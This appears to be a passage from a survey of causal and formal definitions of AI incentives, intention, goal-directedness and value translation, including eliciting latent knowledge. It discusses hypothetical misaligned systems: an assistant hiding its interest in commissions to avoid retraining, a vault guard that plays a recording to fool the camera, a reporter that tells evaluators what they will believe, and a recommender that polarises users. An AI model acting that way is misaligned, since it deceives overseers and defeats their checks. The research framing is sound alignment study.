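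Drawing a diagram also requires knowing which variables affect which others. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues argue that many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrows into a reward, but not of those that run through a person's beliefs. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for adding utilities to a diagram, but the algorithm needs a causal graph of the other variables as input. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram.

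The tests assume that the agent is optimal for the utility in the diagram, but a real agent may be too limited to exploit an incentive. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to agents with limited memory and restricted choices, though so far only to one agent at a time. A trained system may also pursue something other than the reward its developers put in the diagram, in which case the diagram does not accurately describe that system.

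Harm doesn't require an incentive either. Suppose the probability that the recommender's users click on a post is 0.1 higher for polarising posts than for moderate ones, whatever the users' opinions. A system rewarded for clicks predicted from users' original opinions then chooses polarising posts, because their predicted click rate is 0.3 and that of moderate posts is 0.2. It polarises everyone as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines *impact incentives* to cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect.

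The opposite can also happen, because an instrumental control incentive requires only that the effect through a variable change the agent's utility, whether up or down. Suppose a polarising post adds 0.3 to the basic click rate of 0.2, a moderate post adds nothing, and being polarised makes a user 0.1 less likely to click. The system still chooses the polarising post, because its click rate is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the moderate post. The rate would have been 0.5 if the polarising post had left the user's opinion unchanged. By the definition, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinion, even though polarising the user reduces clicks. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition of what an agent intends.

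## Causal definitions of intention and goal-directedness

An incentive is a property of a situation, so it doesn't determine what a particular system pursues. An airline could offer the same commission to the faithful assistant and the commissioned one, and only the second would pursue it. The recommender whose users clicked less after it polarised them had an incentive to control their opinions, but it gained nothing by polarising them. To identify what a system pursues, we need a definition that refers to how that system chooses.

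### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to it.

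The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

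To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in the diagram a second variable, its *mechanism*, which holds the rule for how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position holds the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its policy. Arrows can run between mechanisms. An experimenter finds them by fixing all the mechanisms but one, changing one of the fixed ones, and checking whether the free one responds. Two more interventions reveal what an arrow into a policy means:

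- *Is the variable at the start of the arrow a utility?* Cut that variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds to changes in the variable's mechanism, the agent values it for its own sake. Once the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so it wanted the position only as a means.
- *Is the variable at the end a decision?* Cut it off from everything it affects. If its mechanism stops responding, it had been responding for the sake of those effects. A mouse whose choices no longer moved it would ignore where the cheese was.

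The same kind of experiment separates several of Ana's possible assistants. Suppose each assistant learns of each change before it books.

| | The airline cancels the commission | Storms stop disrupting flights | Ana comes to dislike flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful assistant | no change | more flights | fewer flights |
| Commissioned assistant | fewer flights | more flights | fewer flights |
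| Assistant that wrongly believes Ana loves flying | no change | more flights | fewer flights |
| Assistant with a fixed copy of Ana's old utilities | no change | more flights | no change |
| Assistant with the opposite of Ana's utilities | no change | fewer flights | more flights |

The commissioned assistant and the mistaken one make the same bookings until the commission disappears, when only the commissioned one changes its bookings. The assistant with the fixed copy passes objective matching today, but the last column shows that it isn't following what Ana wants. The hostile assistant again has the same diagram as the faithful one, so we have to tell them apart by the direction of their responses.

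Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram if the experimenter can set every mechanism freely, each agent responds optimally, and some more technical assumptions hold. They also use it to correct earlier diagrams. In the redesigned recommender, which earns a reward for predicted clicks, the click model may have learned from past users. If so, one arrow runs from the mechanism for how opinions change to the mechanism for how the system calculates its reward, and another runs from there to its policy. The ordinary diagram can't show the first arrow, so it wrongly suggests that the system ignores how it influences people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the tests on ordinary diagrams only when no mechanism except a decision's has an incoming arrow.

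### Why the test may require retraining

An existing thermostat would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, so it does not change when its actions start to have different effects. It adapts only if we retrain it in the changed environment.

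If Ana's assistants were frozen in this way, every entry in the table would be "no change". Retraining each of them without commissions would show what the training process selects for, but Ana wants to know about the assistant she already has. Applied to evolution and the humans it produced, the retraining test would identify reproductive fitness as the utility, which is the mistake Christiano warned against. Retraining isn't needed for a system that can take in a description of the change and act on it, as people do.

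The procedure also fails on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a robot share one utility function. Because it distinguishes agents by their goals, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would therefore treat Ana and an assistant perfectly aligned with her as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this.

The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out a utility, the procedure labels its causes as utilities, and if she leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its effects as decisions.

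### Intending an outcome

An agent can have several goals but perform a particular act for only one of them. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one man. The person at the lever would still pull it if doing so had no effect on the man, so they do not intend his death. In a variant, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley will reach them unless it hits the man. The person would have no reason to pull the lever if doing so had no effect on him, so they intend to hit him.

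In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome of its act if some alternative act would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he wouldn't start one, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would be no more willing to leave the garage standing, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

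Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the values of Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y set to the values it would have under π]

and no smaller set would do. Y may need to contain several variables, because an agent may have several reasons that are not enough separately. The definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome, again as few as will do.

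On a day when the sky is certain to be clear, both of Ana's assistants book the flight, which is worth 10 to the faithful one and 15 to the commissioned one. We can then ask what the train would be worth to each if it came with some of the flight's effects.

| What the train is guaranteed to bring as well | Train, to the faithful assistant | Train, to the commissioned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
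| The commission | 6 | 11 |
| As good a trip for Ana as the flight | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 15 |

The faithful assistant intends to give Ana a good trip. The commissioned assistant intends both the good trip and the commission, since neither alone would make the train as good as the flight. So the definition distinguishes the two assistants even when they act identically. When a storm has probability 0.5, the commissioned assistant values the flight at 10 and would value a train with a commission at 11, so it books the flight only for the commission, although it still cares about Ana's trip.

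The definition also distinguishes the two recommenders. In the original example, the polarising post gets a click with probability 0.5. A moderate post would get 0.6 if the user were sure to become polarised anyway, so the system intends to polarise the user. In the version where polarised users click less, the polarising post gets 0.4, and a moderate post shown to a polarised user would get only 0.1. Polarisation is then a side effect, although an instrumental control incentive exists in both versions. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram's arrows allow intention exactly when they allow that incentive. The two versions differ in intention because their click probabilities differ.

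Whether an agent intends an outcome doesn't depend on how likely the outcome is. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. The surgeon intends the patient to survive, not to die, even though death is more likely.

Ward and colleagues accept Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of which variables an agent intends to influence, but object to their account of which values it intends to bring about. As they restate it, an agent intends to bring about a value only if it intends to influence the variable and the value is both possible and the best one for the agent. Suppose some users fall asleep with a video app running, which gives the recommender more reward than anything it could choose to show. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the recommender intends the sleeping users to watch, which it can't affect, but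 doesn't intend users to watch when its own choice of video keeps them watching. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answer in both cases. They prove that an agent can only intend what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

The definition is hard to apply because that last condition refers to the agent's beliefs. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend this killing, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

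*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* proposes a causal rule for utility functions: once we fix a variable's direct effects, its utility shouldn't depend on anything except its own causes. For example, once we know whether an antibiotic relieves a patient's symptoms and whether she reacts badly to it, her risk of a bad reaction no longer affects how good it is to give her the drug. The rule concerns what it is reasonable to value, so we can't use it to identify what a given system does value.

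### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the system would choose optimally after every possible intervention and breaks ties in a particular way.

The test is first applied to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed directly in front of the system, it still carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second system, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so it passes the test.

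The tests on a language model, GPT-4, are single conversations, with no rates over repeated trials:

- A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and the model tells them to call for emergency help instead. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. By the definition, it intended to get the user medical attention.
- The model has instructions to make the user say "banana". It hints at the fruit until the user says it, then stops. It keeps hinting if the user says "apple".
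- In another version, the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model first steers towards "monkey" and then moves on, so it intended the intermediate step as well.
- A user asks for a translation of some French text, which contains instructions for making an explosive, and the model provides it. When the user adds that they already know how to make the explosive, the model refuses. Taken at face value, this means that it had intended to teach them.

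The last result is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so it was not a clean intervention. The same doubt applies to the successful cases. The prompt is a language model's only input, so it is difficult to fix one fact in it without changing what the model infers about everything else.

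Even a clear change of behaviour is weak evidence of intention in a system that is far from optimal. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may ascribe intentions to almost anything that adapts. They argue that GPT-4 responds to its circumstances robustly enough for the definition to apply approximately, but they leave unclear how far this is true of language models.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

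MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. They also criticise the procedure in *Discovering Agents* for not defining what counts as a mechanism, so that whether a system contains an agent can depend on whether we draw its mechanisms as variables.

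Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of a system's choices. One is a uniform guess. The other assumes that the system pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision among n options, the score is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ln m(d | o) − ln(1/n)], where m(d | o) ∝ e^(β · E[U | d, o])

Here o is what the system sees, d is what it chooses, the outer average is over its actual behaviour, and β is the competence that best fits this behaviour. The score runs from 0, if U does not help predict the behaviour, to ln n. For several decisions, we add up their terms.

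In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a step towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

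We can score Ana's assistants in the same way, for her utilities and for her utilities plus the commission.

| Storm probabilities in the data | Assistant | Score for Ana's utilities | Score with the commission added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | faithful | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.2 | commissioned | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 and 0.5, equally common | faithful | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.5, equally common | commissioned | 0.05 | 0.69 |

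If all the trips have a storm probability of 0.2, both assistants get the maximum score for both utility functions. The score depends only on what a system does in the situations where we observe it, so two systems with the same policy get the same score, whatever their reasons for following it. The second pair of rows shows that a better choice of situations helps. But an assistant that only wanted to book flights, and didn't care about Ana, would also book a flight every time, so we couldn't distinguish it from the commissioned one using this data.

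Because β can be negative, a system that minimises U scores as high as one that maximises it. An assistant with exactly the opposite of Ana's utilities would score 0.69 when measured against hers. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

A high score also requires that the goal be hard to achieve by accident. In an experiment on a small grid, the optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when the goal area was four squares long. More policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. If Ana were happy with almost any booking, a record of good trips would be weak evidence that her assistant was trying to please her.

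When nobody knows which utility function to test, one can search for the function that gives the highest score. In the same experiment this score stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. The search must restrict what the utility can depend on, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would be uninformative.

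### Caring about the principal or acting as if one did

The mercenary assistant, which values only money, is a hard case for all three definitions. If its only income is a tenth of what each trip is worth to Ana, it makes the same bookings as the faithful assistant.

The goal-directedness score can't expose it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a target only through some intermediate variable, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. The assistant's pay depends on its bookings only through Ana's trip, so it will look at least as devoted to her trip as to its pay. (They present this as an advantage, since we don't have to look far into the future to find signs of a goal.)

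Ward and colleagues' definition also fails to distinguish the mercenary assistant from the faithful one if we ask only whether each intends Ana to have a good trip. Both do, because the definition counts means as intended along with ends, and the mercenary assistant uses the good trip as a means to get paid. To distinguish them, we also have to ask about the pay. If a worse trip were guaranteed to bring the same pay, the mercenary assistant would be just as content to book it, while the faithful assistant would still want the better trip.

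Kenton and colleagues' procedure already includes the right experiment, because it tests whether a variable still matters to the agent once that variable no longer affects anything else. The evaluator can pay the assistant a flat fee, tell it so, and then change how much Ana enjoys flying. The faithful assistant will adjust its bookings, but the mercenary one has no reason to. Of the three definitions, this one comes closest to separating an agent that cares about its principal from one that merely serves her, though only if the evaluator includes pay in the diagram. Otherwise, the procedure labels Ana's trip as the mercenary assistant's utility.

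It also requires the assistant to believe what we tell it. A commissioned assistant that was hiding its interest in commissions to avoid retraining would make the same bookings as the faithful one, whether or not its developers announced that the commission had been removed. To expose it, the developers would have to vary whether its bookings affect its retraining. That would mean convincing the assistant that nothing it did would affect its future, and it would have good reason to doubt them.

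## Defining the principal's values in the agent's model of the world

So far we have assumed that Ana's utility function and her assistant's both divide the weather into clear and stormy. Suppose the assistant's model instead has three states (light winds, gusts and gales) and no variable for storms. Objective matching requires comparing v(x) with u(x) for every outcome x, but the two functions now have no outcomes in common. We can't say whether they are the same until somebody specifies how to translate one set of outcomes into the other.

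Let φ(s | s′) be the share of the agent's state s′ that we count as Ana's state s, with the shares for each s′ adding up to 1. The *translated utility function* is

u′(a, s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · u(a, s)

If each of the agent's states corresponds to exactly one of hers, this is just her own function applied to the translated state.

Light winds count as clear weather and a gale counts as a storm, but Ana has never had to decide how to classify gusts. If φ maps gusts to clear weather, the flight is worth 10 to her in gusts, and the assistant should book it. If φ maps them to a storm, the flight is worth 0. If φ splits them evenly between the two, the flight is worth 5, and the train is still better. Her utilities are the same in all three cases, and the assistant may know exactly how hard the wind will blow, so this isn't a disagreement about probabilities. Somebody has to choose φ, and for some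 pairs of models there may be several equally good choices or no good one.

### When an agent changes its own model

An agent can run into this problem with its own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces its *ontology*, the variables and categories in which it describes the world. Suppose programmers give an agent that knows classical physics the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it is no longer obvious which states meet the goal. The programmers could have defined the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever the agent learns, but the readings are only a proxy for the state of the region, which is what the programmers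 care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

De Blanc's solution is a procedure that finds φ automatically. It covers models with finitely many hidden states. In each model, a set of probabilities T gives the next state after each action, and another set A gives what the agent senses in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and a map ψ in the other direction, such that for every action

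ψT₀φ ≈ T₁,  φT₁ψ ≈ T₀,  A₀φ ≈ A₁,  A₁ψ ≈ A₀

The first condition means that we can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The last two mean that corresponding states should look alike to the agent. The procedure adds up the mismatches, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and makes the total as small as it can. (The formula printed in the paper translates the sensor predictions once too often, so its matrices don't fit together, but the text is clear.)

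De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map the procedure found and what would have happened to a different goal.

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
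|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The middle square gets half credit under the other goal, and it is harder to say whether that is correct.

This map was the best result from ten runs with random starting points, which produced several different maps. A better search would help, but two maps can also tie exactly. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, and nothing it does will move the coin or reveal it. Its new model also contains a sealed coin. Mapping heads to heads and mapping heads to tails both satisfy all four conditions perfectly, but they give the agent opposite goals. The agent can't use the names of the states to choose between the maps, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure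 of the models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions, which is reasonable for one agent that has changed its model of the world, but not for Ana and her assistant.

### Values that refer to hidden variables

The sealed coin is contrived, but people care about many things they will never observe. In Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a person senses only light and sound and infers trees, cars and other people from them. Her utility function takes these inferred variables as inputs. It depends on their true values rather than her estimates, because she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a good life somewhere, even if she never finds out.

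This makes her utility function hard to learn by asking. Suppose an AI system shows her pictures from possible worlds and has her rank the worlds. She will rank a world low if its pictures include news of a genocide, but she can't object to a genocide that the pictures leave out, so the system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects. Some actions may not fit into her model of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's.

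The system should aim at the real values of the variables in the principal's model, but those variables may not exist in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the system uses this person's model, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses its own, the utility function is missing an input. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond".

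φ can still have candidates when the agent's model is missing a variable. Suppose Ana pays €20 extra to avoid row 13 because she thinks it is unlucky, and the assistant's model has no variable for luck. "Unlucky seat" could translate as a seat in row 13, as a seat that Ana will worry about, or as nothing at all. With the first translation, the assistant always pays the €20. With the second, it pays only if she is going to notice the row number, and with the third it never pays. If Ana has always noticed the row number in the past, her bookings fit the first two translations equally well.

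In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that how to settle such cases depends on the principal's preferences, so nobody should impose a general method from outside. On this view, people have often discovered that something they valued didn't exist, and an AI system should learn how they would endorse dealing with it. Demski seems right that the principal should choose φ. But what Ana would endorse is also a variable in her model, so the assistant needs at least one good translation before it can ask her about the others.

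### The diamond and the camera

Even if a correct translation exists, training may not select it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best.

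In this example, keeping the diamond is worth 1, losing it is worth 0, and a thief is on the way. The diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.3 if the system leaves the doors open, and 0.9 if it locks them. In training, the system can't affect the camera, so the camera shows the diamond exactly when it is there. Later, the system learns to feed the camera a recording.

| Plan | Possible in training | Expected utility if "diamond" means the diamond | Expected utility if "diamond" means the camera image |
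|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doors open | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lock the doors | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Play a recording | no | 0.3 | 1 |
| Play a recording and lock the doors | no | 0.9 | 1 |

Both translations fit the training data perfectly and differ only when something alters the camera. An agent that uses the second translation prefers to play the recording, and then has no reason to lock the doors. Both versions of the agent have the principal's utility function, with 1 for "diamond" and 0 for its absence, so objective matching can't distinguish them until we specify φ.

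More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on people staying ahead of a system that is searching for ways to fool them. They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is there. The system must somehow represent that a recording is playing in order to predict the footage correctly. They therefore consider training a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal workings.

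One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, computes the human's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator can check each point for a diamond. Another, the *human simulator*, computes what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and people can reliably label only those cases.

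In the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues, the system knows what we mean by "diamond" and can predict how people would use the word in any situation. But a human simulator relies on the same knowledge, so having it doesn't make the system answer from the right variables.

The report proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any conceivable case where it fails. Here are some of the rounds:

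- The builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, and an observer might not think of that one, so a reporter that copies the observer makes mistakes in training. The breaker answers with a reporter that checks for everything a human could think of. It passes, and fails later when the system uses physics that no human knows.
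- The builder penalises complicated reporters, because simulating a person requires her whole model of the world, whereas translating requires only her concepts. But the simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translator may keep growing, so eventually the penalty favours the simulator.
- The builder penalises reporters for relying on whatever the predictor works out last, such as the final footage. The breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether he steals anything.
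- The builder limits how much computation a reporter can use. This is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated. But it fails if simulating a person's reasoning turns out to be cheap for the questions in training.

A method that loses this game could still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues want one that always works because they fear that methods good enough for human-level AI would fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to replace them. In 2021, none of their proposals met that standard, and Christiano put the chance that any method could at about 50%.

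### A limit on training by feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem about the choice between these two reporters. In its causal influence diagram, an agent sees measurements and a question, and gives an answer. An evaluator forms a best guess from what it can observe, and the agent's utility is 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The diamond can therefore affect the agent's utility only through the evaluator.

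An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives whatever answer the evaluator will believe. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if its policy is optimal in all of them.

Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one in some other situation. The theorem is that a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This is because the true answer and the evaluator's answer are always the same in training, so the same policies are optimal whichever one is rewarded. The evaluation simulator is therefore robustly capable on the training situations, and an indifferent method may produce any such agent.

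The paper calls a method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that perfect feedback in training never excludes the evaluation simulator. It doesn't show that the simulator is likely, and a method that produced honest agents 99.9% of the time would be consistent with it.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. That doesn't follow without indifference. A method that scores only behaviour may still tend to find simple agents first, and if developers could prove that the honest agent was the simpler one, the theorem wouldn't apply.

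A second theorem concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose they always mistake a glass replica for the diamond, and the agent can tell the difference. When a replica has replaced the diamond, answering "the diamond is gone" earns 0 and "the diamond is there" earns 1, so every robustly capable agent gives the dishonest answer. Occasional random mistakes don't have this effect. This theorem is more worrying in practice than the first, because it doesn't require indifference and human evaluators make predictable mistakes. It assumes that the agent's answer affects only the agent's own utility, which holds for a system that only reports but not for one that also operates the doors.

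Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The agent has a variable for the diamond and knows that the question is about it, yet training may still teach it to answer a different question. So this difficulty would remain even if we had solved the pointers problem. The paper leaves open whether feedback based on an agent's internal workings could do better, and what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the agent's model.

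### When two models must share a variable

Some variables are less precarious than luck or ghosts. Wentworth points out that examining one tree tells us something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a person can be sure that another model determines one of her variables.

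Take two things that both Ana and the assistant can observe, X₁ and X₂, and suppose that they make the same predictions about them. Each of them also has a hidden variable that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Let Λ be Ana's. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
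- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ is a function of the assistant's hidden variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. That function is the φ we need.

Redundancy makes Ana's variable Λ part of what the two observations have in common. The assistant's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because the assistant might use X₁ as its hidden variable. X₁ trivially explains the relationship, since nothing about X₁ remains unknown once we know it. Λ is then a function of the assistant's variable only if X₁ alone determines Λ, and the same goes for X₂.

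For example, we can determine the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about those of a distant one. De Blanc's agent may therefore be able to keep its goal. Its new model may not contain atoms, but if it makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas and explains how they are related, it contains enough information to recover the temperature.

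The sealed coin fails redundancy because no observation reveals it, and a storm can fail it too. Suppose two weather stations each report either a storm or no storm, and agree 80% of the time. A storm may be what makes them agree, but neither report establishes on its own that there is one. An assistant could use the first station's report as its hidden variable and predict both reports as well as Ana does, without having any variable that determines whether there is a storm. No variable is a natural latent for these two reports. Any variable that each report determines on its own would have the same value for every pair of reports, and such a constant can't explain why the reports tend to agree.

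Real observations rarely determine anything exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, the other model leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The second batch nearly always reveals whether most tosses in the first were heads, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Mediation holds exactly, so anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

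This is a strong result for variables that qualify, because it covers every model that meets the assumptions, whatever its internal structure. But Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and many of the things people care about may not be natural latents. The proof also doesn't show where in the other model to look. And a more capable agent will predict some things better than Ana can, so the two won't agree about those observations and the theorem won't apply to them.

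Wentworth and Lorell report no tests of their conditions on trained networks. As evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts, they cite babies learning a word from a handful of examples, and research that finds apparently human concepts inside neural networks. This evidence makes it plausible that natural latents are common, but it doesn't show that any particular concept is one.

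The theorem also does not determine what "diamond" means in the vault. Let X₁ be the camera footage and X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. In training, either is enough to show whether the diamond is there, so its presence can be a natural latent. But "the camera shows a diamond" has the same value as "the diamond is there" in every training case, so the two are the same variable under the theorem. Once the system can play a recording, the footage no longer determines whether the diamond is there, and the redundancy condition fails.

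It may fail only slightly on average. If 1% of the footage that shows a diamond is fake, a viewer who sees the diamond has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, and the approximate theorem's result is still reassuring. But that average holds only if fakes stay rare, and a system that searches for the plan with the best footage could choose a fake every time.

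## What behaviour reveals about beliefs and goals

During training, a system that wanted the diamond and one that wanted the camera image would have behaved identically. Most of the definitions so far refer to an agent's utility function, its beliefs or both, but an observer can often see only the agent's choices. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data determine it uniquely. Identifiability matters to an assistant that uses Ana's bookings to learn what she wants, and to Ana when she uses the assistant's bookings to learn what it wants.

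### Recovering utilities from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can work very well when its assumptions hold. Suppose Ana is slightly erratic and chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(EU/σ), where σ measures how erratic she is. Her choices then satisfy

ln(P(flight) / P(train)) = (EU(flight) − EU(train)) / σ

Let σ be 1. She books the flight 88% of the time when a storm has probability 0.2, and 27% of the time when it has probability 0.5. The flight must therefore be worth 2 more than the train in the first case and 1 less in the second. If we set the value of the stormy flight to 0, the clear flight must be worth 10 and the train 6. An observer who assumed the wrong σ would get these numbers multiplied by a constant, which makes no difference to objective matching. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong σ is just as harmless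 over many steps.

If Ana never erred, her bookings would show only which option she preferred at each probability. Many utility functions would fit, including a constant one, because every booking is optimal for someone who values all outcomes equally. Skalse and Abate point out that Ng and Russell acknowledged this kind of ambiguity when they introduced the problem in 2000.

The calculation also assumed that Ana believed the forecasts. If she thought storms were half as likely as forecast, the same bookings would mean that the clear flight was worth 20 to her and the train 16.

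### What each assumption costs

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover a person's preferences, beliefs and discount factor together from behaviour, because there are too many unknowns. Suppose Ana is either at home or with her client, and decides each day whether to stay or travel to the other place. Two numbers describe her behaviour, the probability that she travels from home and the probability that she travels from her client. But her rewards for the four possible actions, her four beliefs about where they lead and her discount factor make nine unknowns.

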